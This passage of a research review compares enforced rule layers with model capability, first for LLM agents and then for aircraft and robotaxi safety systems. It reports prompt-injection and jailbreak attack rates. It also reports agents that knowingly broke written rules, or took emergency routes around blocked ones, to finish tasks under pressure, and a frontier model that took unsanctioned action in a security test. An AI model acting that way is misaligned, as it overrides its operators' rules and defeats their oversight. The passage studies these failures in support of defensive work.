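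The interaction is much smaller within the Qwen3 family. Enforcement helped the 8-billion-parameter model 3 points more than the 32-billion-parameter model on the retail tasks and 9 points more on the airline tasks.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result with newer models. They tested five Qwen models on 278 τ²-bench tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. They wrote 45 rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that their filter applies the rules exactly as written. The filter refuses a call if it cannot evaluate a rule because data is missing, whereas the checks by Reddy and colleagues let a call through if the check crashes.

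The five models made at least 33 forbidden changes to the database in 1,390 runs without enforcement, and none with it, again because enforcement blocks such changes by design. In the table, the enforced condition includes an explanation of each refusal. A recovered action is one the agent carried out after a refusal, once it had met the missing requirement.

| Model (parameters) | Tasks completed, no enforcement | Tasks completed, enforced | Refused actions recovered |
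|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (0.8 billion) | 48.9% | 45.3% | 5 of 276 |
| Qwen3.5 (2 billion) | 68.3% | 72.7% | 13 of 104 |
| Qwen3.5 (4 billion) | 83.8% | 82.4% | 12 of 42 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 84.9% | 83.1% | 8 of 46 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 77.7% | 71.2% | 10 of 58 |

The largest model comes from a later release and ran with different settings, so the other four allow a fairer comparison of size. The gap between the smallest model and the 9-billion-parameter model is 36 points without enforcement and 38 points with it. The rules made the small model compliant, as they would any model, but did not give it any of the skill it lacked.

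The difference from Kamath and colleagues' result probably has several causes. In Sankar and colleagues' study, an agent can get credit for completing a task even if it broke a rule, so the small models had less to gain from enforcement. Those models also rarely made forbidden changes in the first place. Finally, a model whose call is refused with an explanation has to correct the call itself, whereas rewriting the call until it passes does part of the correction for the model.

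The last column shows that the smallest model recovered 2% of its refused actions, while the 4-billion-parameter model recovered 29%. No model could recover them all, because many refused actions should never go ahead, but the smallest model also had far more refusals.

A filter could supply some of this skill too. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. It found such a change for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, typically in 2 milliseconds. They tested it only on recorded conversations, so no agent has yet used its corrections.

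Enforcement made more difference when someone was attacking the agent. Sankar and colleagues also used DTap, a benchmark in which malicious instructions reach the agent directly or through the data it reads. Without enforcement, direct attacks succeeded in 47% of cases against the smallest model and 74% against the 9-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the larger model was better at carrying out instructions. Enforcement cut these rates to 3% and 11%.

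The rules allowed the agents to read data but not to change it, so success on legitimate tasks fell from 53% to 12.5% across all models. Success stayed the same (75%) only in the phone-company tasks, which rarely require changes, while successful direct attacks there fell from 55% to 2%. About half of the legitimate tasks that failed because of enforcement were medical tasks in which the filter had refused to register the patient.

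Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, finds that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters do substantially better when they have tools and reason step by step. Unlike external rules, these aids help the model with the task without limiting what it may do.

### Relying on a larger model

The alternative is to use a model capable and well-trained enough to follow the rules unaided. With ordinary customers, compliance improves with capability. On Kamath and colleagues' retail tasks, the three Qwen3 models, from smallest to largest, broke no rules in 23%, 31% and 38% of runs, compared with 92% for GPT-5 and 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on the airline tasks, the two commercial models still broke a rule in about 30% of runs.

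The pattern changes when the customer wants the agent to break a rule. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 such retail tasks. In one, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card and threatens to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its prompt forbade it. Across all 17 tasks, it followed the rules in only 24% of runs, compared with 53% for Qwen3-8B and 71% for GPT-5. The exact figures mean little with so few tasks, but they show that greater capability did not guarantee compliance. A weak model may also comply only because it never gets far enough to do harm.

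Those models are about a year old. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests the newer Claude Sonnet 5 in situations designed to provoke violations. The agent made forbidden calls in over 98% of episodes without the policy, and in 13% to 15% with the policy in its prompt. Three other models, used as guards without being trained for the job, let through violations in about 10% to 17% of episodes, which is no clear improvement over putting the policy in the prompt. A trained guard let them through in about 8%.

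An agent can also break a rule it has read in order to finish a task. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 open models in simulated organisations and gave them 97 kinds of task that they could not finish without breaking a rule. In one example, company rules require two people to sign off a payment, but only one has done so and nobody else is available. The only acceptable outcome is to stop and report back.

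In some runs, the agent was under pressure to finish. It was instructed not to leave the task undone, and if it stopped early, an automatic message prompted it to continue, up to six times.

| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without pressure | Violations under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98% of the violations of documented rules under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it first used a work tool. In 89% of a sample of these runs, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. The agents usually cited the user's goal as their justification.

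Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke documented rules in 1% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 90%. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest Gemma model in the test broke fewer rules than gpt-oss-120b with about a tenth as many parameters. These rates don't apply to everyday work, because Lee and colleagues designed every task to force a conflict.

*Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) reports a similar spread on a different task, in which models develop ideas over several rounds of conversation and must keep to stated constraints. Under pressure, violation rates ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B when one language model judged the results. With another judge, the range was 42% to 99%. The ranking of models is therefore more informative than the rates, although the ranking also changed somewhat with the judge.

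*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents that break a limit because they misunderstand or forget it from agents that understand it and break it to improve their results. More capability should reduce the first kind of failure. The second kind depends on what training has taught the model to prefer, and a more capable model may be better at finding ways around a limit. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a frontier model that took unsanctioned action during one of the institute's security tests.

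An enforced rule works equally well against both kinds of failure if it covers every route. In Lee and colleagues' sample, agents most often broke a rule by using an emergency option after the normal route was blocked. The documents allowed that option only in certain situations, such as during an open incident, but the tools let the agent use it anyway. A check on both routes would have stopped the payment with the missing signature whatever the agent's reasoning, while a check on only the normal route would have relied on the agent not to look for another.

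Developers can also train a small model to be safer. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models are more vulnerable than large ones to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Its method trains a small model to reason about safety when a request resembles a known type of jailbreak. This reduced successful attacks by up to 17% compared with training the model simply to refuse. The paper also notes that extensive refusal training can make a small model worse at other tasks, because small models have little spare capacity.

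### What the rules leave to the model

A larger model has a clearer advantage on requirements that no enforced rule covers. Sankar and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each run followed the whole written policy, including the parts they had not turned into code. With enforcement and explanations in place, the judge flagged violations in 8.8% of runs with the 0.8-billion model, 12.1% with the 2-billion model, 4.4% and 5.1% with the next two sizes, and 2.6% with the largest. All five models ran under the same rules, so the differences come from the models or from the judge's mistakes. Such mistakes are a concern because the judge was the largest of the five models, so it was also assessing its own runs.

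The two-by-two test can also be run with the same measure, which is not guaranteed to be zero. Enforcement with explanations reduced the smallest model's rate from 14.4% to 8.8% and left the 9-billion-parameter model's rate at 5.1%. The rules made up for only part of the smallest model's disadvantage in compliance.

Some harm does not come from a tool call. In all 289 attacks that still succeeded against Sankar and colleagues' filter, the harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, and the agent had changed nothing in the database. Among customer-service and travel attacks that depended only on the text of the reply, enforcement reduced the success rate from 41% to 30%. A filter on tool calls cannot recognise a false diagnosis, so the model has to get the diagnosis right, or another model has to catch the error.

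In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do that second job. They gave each model a conversation and a written policy with about 20 rules on average, and asked which rules the conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54% of cases when the rules were independent. This measure is strict, because a judge that was right about each rule 97% of the time would get all 20 right in only 54% of cases. GPT-5.5's score fell to 35% when some rules created exceptions to others, and to 13% when the policy also used invented concepts to imitate rules that an organisation introduces after the model's training.

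## Records and accident reports from deployed systems

Almost all the evidence so far comes from proofs, simulators and short laboratory trials, in which researchers chose the dangers. Rule layers in daily service also face dangers that nobody planned for. Two such layers have long public records: the system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground and the checks on Waymo's driverless taxis.

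### A rule that takes over from the pilot

Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, are concentrating on a target or have lost their sense of up and down. The US Air Force first tried warning systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, these could not help an unconscious pilot, and they often went off so early that pilots ignored or disabled them. The accident rate per flight hour did not change. The engineers working on a successor concluded that it had to be "nuisance free" and fly the recovery itself if necessary.

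The result was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes how it works. In outline, the system does the following:

1. Predict the path the jet would follow if a recovery began now.
2. Compare this path with a profile of the terrain, built from elevation data stored on board.
3. As soon as the path touches the profile, roll the jet upright and pull up at about 5 g until it is clear of the terrain.

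The pilot can cancel the recovery at any time.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 250 m/s (900 km/h), and needs one second to roll upright. It loses about 180 metres during the roll. If its speed stays constant, the pull-up then takes

height lost = (v²/g) × ln((5 − cos 45°) / (5 − 1)) ≈ 450 metres

The system therefore has to act about 630 metres above the ground, 3.6 seconds before impact. A simpler rule, such as "pull up below 630 metres", would save the same jet but interrupt every low-level flight. Auto GCAS does not intervene when a jet is flying level 100 metres above flat ground, because that jet needs hardly any height to recover.

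The engineers limited nuisance activations by making Auto GCAS wait until the last moment to intervene. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the system must not disturb manoeuvres such as low-level flight and strafing (diving to fire at targets on the ground). Like model predictive shielding, Auto GCAS tests whether the fallback would still work, not how well the pilot is flying.

Air Combat Command describes a training flight in which a student lost consciousness and the jet went into a steep dive. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, estimated that the student had less than four seconds to live. The jet then rolled upright, pulled up at 5 g and levelled off. The instructor and student could not confirm that the system, rather than the student, had flown the recovery until they watched a recording of the cockpit display after the mission.

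The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved by the system since September 2014. The laboratory also attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into terrain and says the system can prevent 98% of these. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent about 73% of all F-16 deaths, but the 98% is an estimate of what the system can do. The count of saves is more reliable, although each one depends on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered in time, which is easy to make when the pilot was unconscious.

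An unconscious pilot is about as incapable as a controller can be, so these cases support the claim that a good filter works regardless of who is flying. They do not show that a small model could fly the aircraft, because the pilot still has to wake up, complete the mission and land. Auto GCAS's rule is also unusually easy to enforce because the ground does not move, the aircraft can measure its own position and speed, and one short manoeuvre is nearly always a good fallback.

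### How Waymo combines learned models with checks

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, faces a harder problem because its cars have to recognise most of the dangers they avoid. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo first trains a teacher model that is too large to make decisions in real time on a car. It then trains a smaller student model to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, and the student runs on the car.

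The models combine data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They also draw on a slower model that interprets images using general knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the lane beside it may be physically clear but the sensible response is to take another route or turn around.

The student model proposes a path, and a separate layer on the car checks it. To allow this check, the model represents the scene partly as explicit objects and road features, not only as numbers inside the network. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

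Waymo's system has a safety filter, but it is not a small learner inside hand-written rules. Waymo describes the filter as "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so at least part of it appears to be learned. The company also argues for fewer and larger models, which can learn from data what is relevant instead of depending on "brittle human priors". The student model is small only compared with its teacher, and it gets its skill from that teacher, as the drone controller did from its 1,000 teachers. Neither post gives the student's size or how often the filter rejects its paths.

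Waymo does not expect larger models to make the checks unnecessary. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that safe deployment takes more than better AI, because even the best models with trillions of parameters "still hallucinate".

The combination has a good crash record. Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers, published in September 2026, covers 271 million driverless miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's finding of 82% fewer injury crashes, and Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply about 1,025 injury crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about 185 for Waymo's cars.

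An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on roughly 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, cautions that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

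Both studies compare the whole system with human drivers, and neither compares it with the same learned driver running without the validation layer. Nobody outside Waymo can therefore tell how much of the improvement comes from that layer.

Individual failures reveal more about the rules, because investigators reconstruct them step by step. The repair depends on whether a rule received wrong input, a sound rule was applied in a situation its designers did not foresee, or no rule covered the danger.

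### The Boeing 737 MAX: wrong input

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and further forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), these engines tend to push the nose up further. Boeing added a program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counteract this. MCAS had no learned parts, and the controller it corrected was a human pilot.

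In its original form, MCAS worked as follows:

1. Read the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
2. If the angle is too high while the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, tilt the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down. The program could move it by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, which took about nine seconds.
3. Stop if the pilot uses the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser.
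4. Start again five seconds after the pilot releases the switches if the measured angle is still too high.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. In its final report (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain countered it more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

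On 10 March 2019, soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. After MCAS, the automatic trim system, had pushed the nose down twice, the crew cut the power to the stabiliser motor, as Boeing's procedure required. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

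In both accidents the rule acted on wrong input. Lowering the nose is the right response to a dangerously high angle of attack, but neither aircraft was at one. Better sensing would have prevented both crashes, and a better rule would have used the second sensor each aircraft already carried, which was giving a plausible reading.

The US Federal Aviation Administration required such a rule when it cleared the aircraft to fly again in 2020. The revised MCAS compares the two sensors and switches itself off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. In the two accidents, the sensors differed by about 21 and 59 degrees, so the check would have kept MCAS off on both flights. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and it can no longer move the stabiliser further than a pilot can offset by pulling back on the control column.

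With two sensors, a program can detect that the readings disagree but cannot determine which is correct. Switching MCAS off is still an acceptable fallback because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Switching off would not work for a controller that must keep acting, such as the one for Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank.

A more capable controller might also have prevented the first accident. The day before, another crew flew the same Lion Air aircraft with the same faulty sensor, cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. But a rule layer is meant to compensate for a pilot's limits, so it fails at its purpose if only an especially capable pilot can survive its errors.

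Boeing's safety assessment of the automatic correction depended on the assumed skill of the pilots. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it. Boeing had tested this assumption by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. A real failure also set off other alarms, including a violently shaking control column.

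Auto GCAS and MCAS both override the pilot, but the clearest difference between them is how easily the pilot can stop them. An F-16 pilot can end an Auto GCAS recovery with one action. On the original 737 MAX, the trim switches stopped MCAS for only five seconds, and the pilot had to use different switches to disable it.

### The Cruise crash: a sound rule after a wrong judgement

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The two companies commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. It established the following sequence:

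1. The taxi braked hard but hit the woman, ran over her and stopped.
2. Its software detected a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on the side of the car.
3. For this kind of collision, the program's response was to pull out of the way of traffic.
4. The taxi drove on with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) before stopping again.

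She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In this case the rule received the wrong input, because the software classified the collision as a side impact when a person was under the car. One could also say that the rule was sound but the situation was unforeseen, since the programmers had evidently not provided for a person low on the ground in front of the car. The first explanation is a reason to improve the software that classifies collisions, and the second is a reason to have the car respond more cautiously whenever that software could be wrong.

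A more capable perception model would probably have prevented the dragging without new sensors. One of the car's cameras recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them as part of a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

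A better rule could also have prevented it, even with the same perception. "After any collision, stay where you are until a person has checked" requires only that the car detect an impact, which it did. But a car following this rule would block a lane after every scraped bumper, perhaps for a long time. Cruise recalled its 950 cars the following month and changed their response to collisions. It said a car with the new software would have stayed still in this crash.

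The taxi had already stopped, and staying stopped would have needed hardly any skill. An aircraft has no such fallback. The taxi's more complicated response made things worse because it required a better understanding of the scene than the taxi had.

### Waymo on the freeway: cause not yet established

Waymo's freeway failures began months before the November 2026 failure that led California to act. Waymo described the earlier failures in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the later counts.

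| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered planned freeway construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updated the software on all affected cars, and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
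| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

California's regulator singled out an incident on 5 November. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a moving roadblock on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that the Route 101 incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions".

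Nobody has publicly established why the cars entered the closure. The July filing leaves the cause field blank and describes the defect as a failure to recognise the construction zone "and/or" too much priority on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June update addressed both possibilities by improving recognition, giving construction zones more weight and making cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and gave its remote staff more ways to help.

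Waymo has given even less detail about the November incidents. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, according to the company, a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving there in "unusual circumstances". By the end of the month, Waymo's only remedy was to keep its 4,488 cars off freeways.

The failure therefore can't be classified yet. If the cars did not recognise the closure, the rule against entering it received wrong input, and a more capable perception model or an up-to-date feed of roadworks could help. If they recognised it but swerved into it to avoid something else, two sensible rules conflicted and the engineers had not settled which should take priority. Ranking the rules better would then help more than improving perception. If the checks did not treat some kinds of closure as forbidden, a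 rule was missing.

All three explanations have to account for why the validation layer, which is supposed to check every path against traffic laws, did not keep the cars out. Either it accepted these paths or its response was ineffective. If it depends on the same perception as the driver, both could miss the same closure. Waymo has not published enough detail to show whether this happened.

The counts do not show whether the June update helped. The July filing lists 13 entries over 38 days in April and May, and there were 11 later incidents over 40 days in October and November. The rate per mile might still have fallen a great deal if the cars drove many more freeway miles in the autumn. The two counts may also be based on different definitions.

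### Three Waymo failures with a clearer mechanism

Waymo's other recalls are less prominent but easier to classify. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane and slowed down but did not stop. Since the cars had detected the danger, the weakness was in their response. A rule to stop before deep water would be adequate, but the car would still have to estimate the depth to avoid stopping for every large puddle.

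Another recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. The rule had no input while the view was blocked. A better rule would be to keep obeying the last instruction until a new one arrives, which requires memory but no additional sensor. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November. In its August post, the company had used an officer's hand signals as an example of a scene that needs its slower, more knowledgeable model. However, understanding a signal is not enough to determine what the car should do when it loses sight of the officer.

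Waymo's school-bus failures look like an easy case for a hand-written rule. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped, or began to, and then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo updated its software in late 2025. According to Claims Journal, most of the recorded violations came after the update, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed.

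The rule is one sentence long, and the cars had often obeyed the first half of it. If the regulator confirms that the update failed, this will be a case in which a company with both a large model and a rule layer could not reliably enforce a precise legal requirement. The inquiry may instead find that the remaining violations have a different cause.

### Gaps in the records

The F-16 count includes only saves, while the accident reports cover only failures. Nobody writes a report when a filter brakes a taxi in time. The six failures described here therefore cannot show how often rule layers fail or which kind of failure is most common.

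The missing comparison without the rule layer would be hard to obtain on the road, because switching off a working safety check could get people hurt, but a simulator could provide it. Waymo could simulate what would have happened if its cars had followed the paths that its validation layer rejected, and publish the number of crashes. This would measure how much the layer adds to one particular driving model. Repeating the test with a smaller student model would show whether the layer made up for the difference in capability.

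Safety rules look easier to write in hindsight than they are. The rule "do not move with a person under the car" is obvious after the Cruise crash, but to write it beforehand, engineers would have had to think of this situation among thousands of others. The rule would also have worked only if the car could tell that someone was there. The check on the two 737 MAX sensors also looks more obvious in hindsight, though engineers had less excuse for missing it because the failure of a single sensor is a standard case in aircraft design.

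Rare disasters are hard to measure even with a large fleet. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of average driving would involve about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison of fatal crashes. Failures also come in groups because the cars run the same software. All seven of the May entries happened on one day. A single repair can correct every car at once, but until it arrives, thousands of cars have the same gap in their rules.

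Much of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in the result. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had submitted a false report to influence the federal investigation of the San Francisco crash. The report left out that the car had dragged the woman. The investigation Cruise commissioned was much more complete, but it began only after the omission had become a scandal.

None of these systems pairs a small learned model with hand-written rules. Auto GCAS and MCAS corrected human pilots, and the robotaxis relied on extensive learned perception. The compressed collision-avoidance networks described earlier are closer to this design, but their published results come from stored tables, not from flights. Operators of small learned controllers in warehouses, factories or drones may have relevant records, but few publish how often a filter intervened or what happened when it failed.
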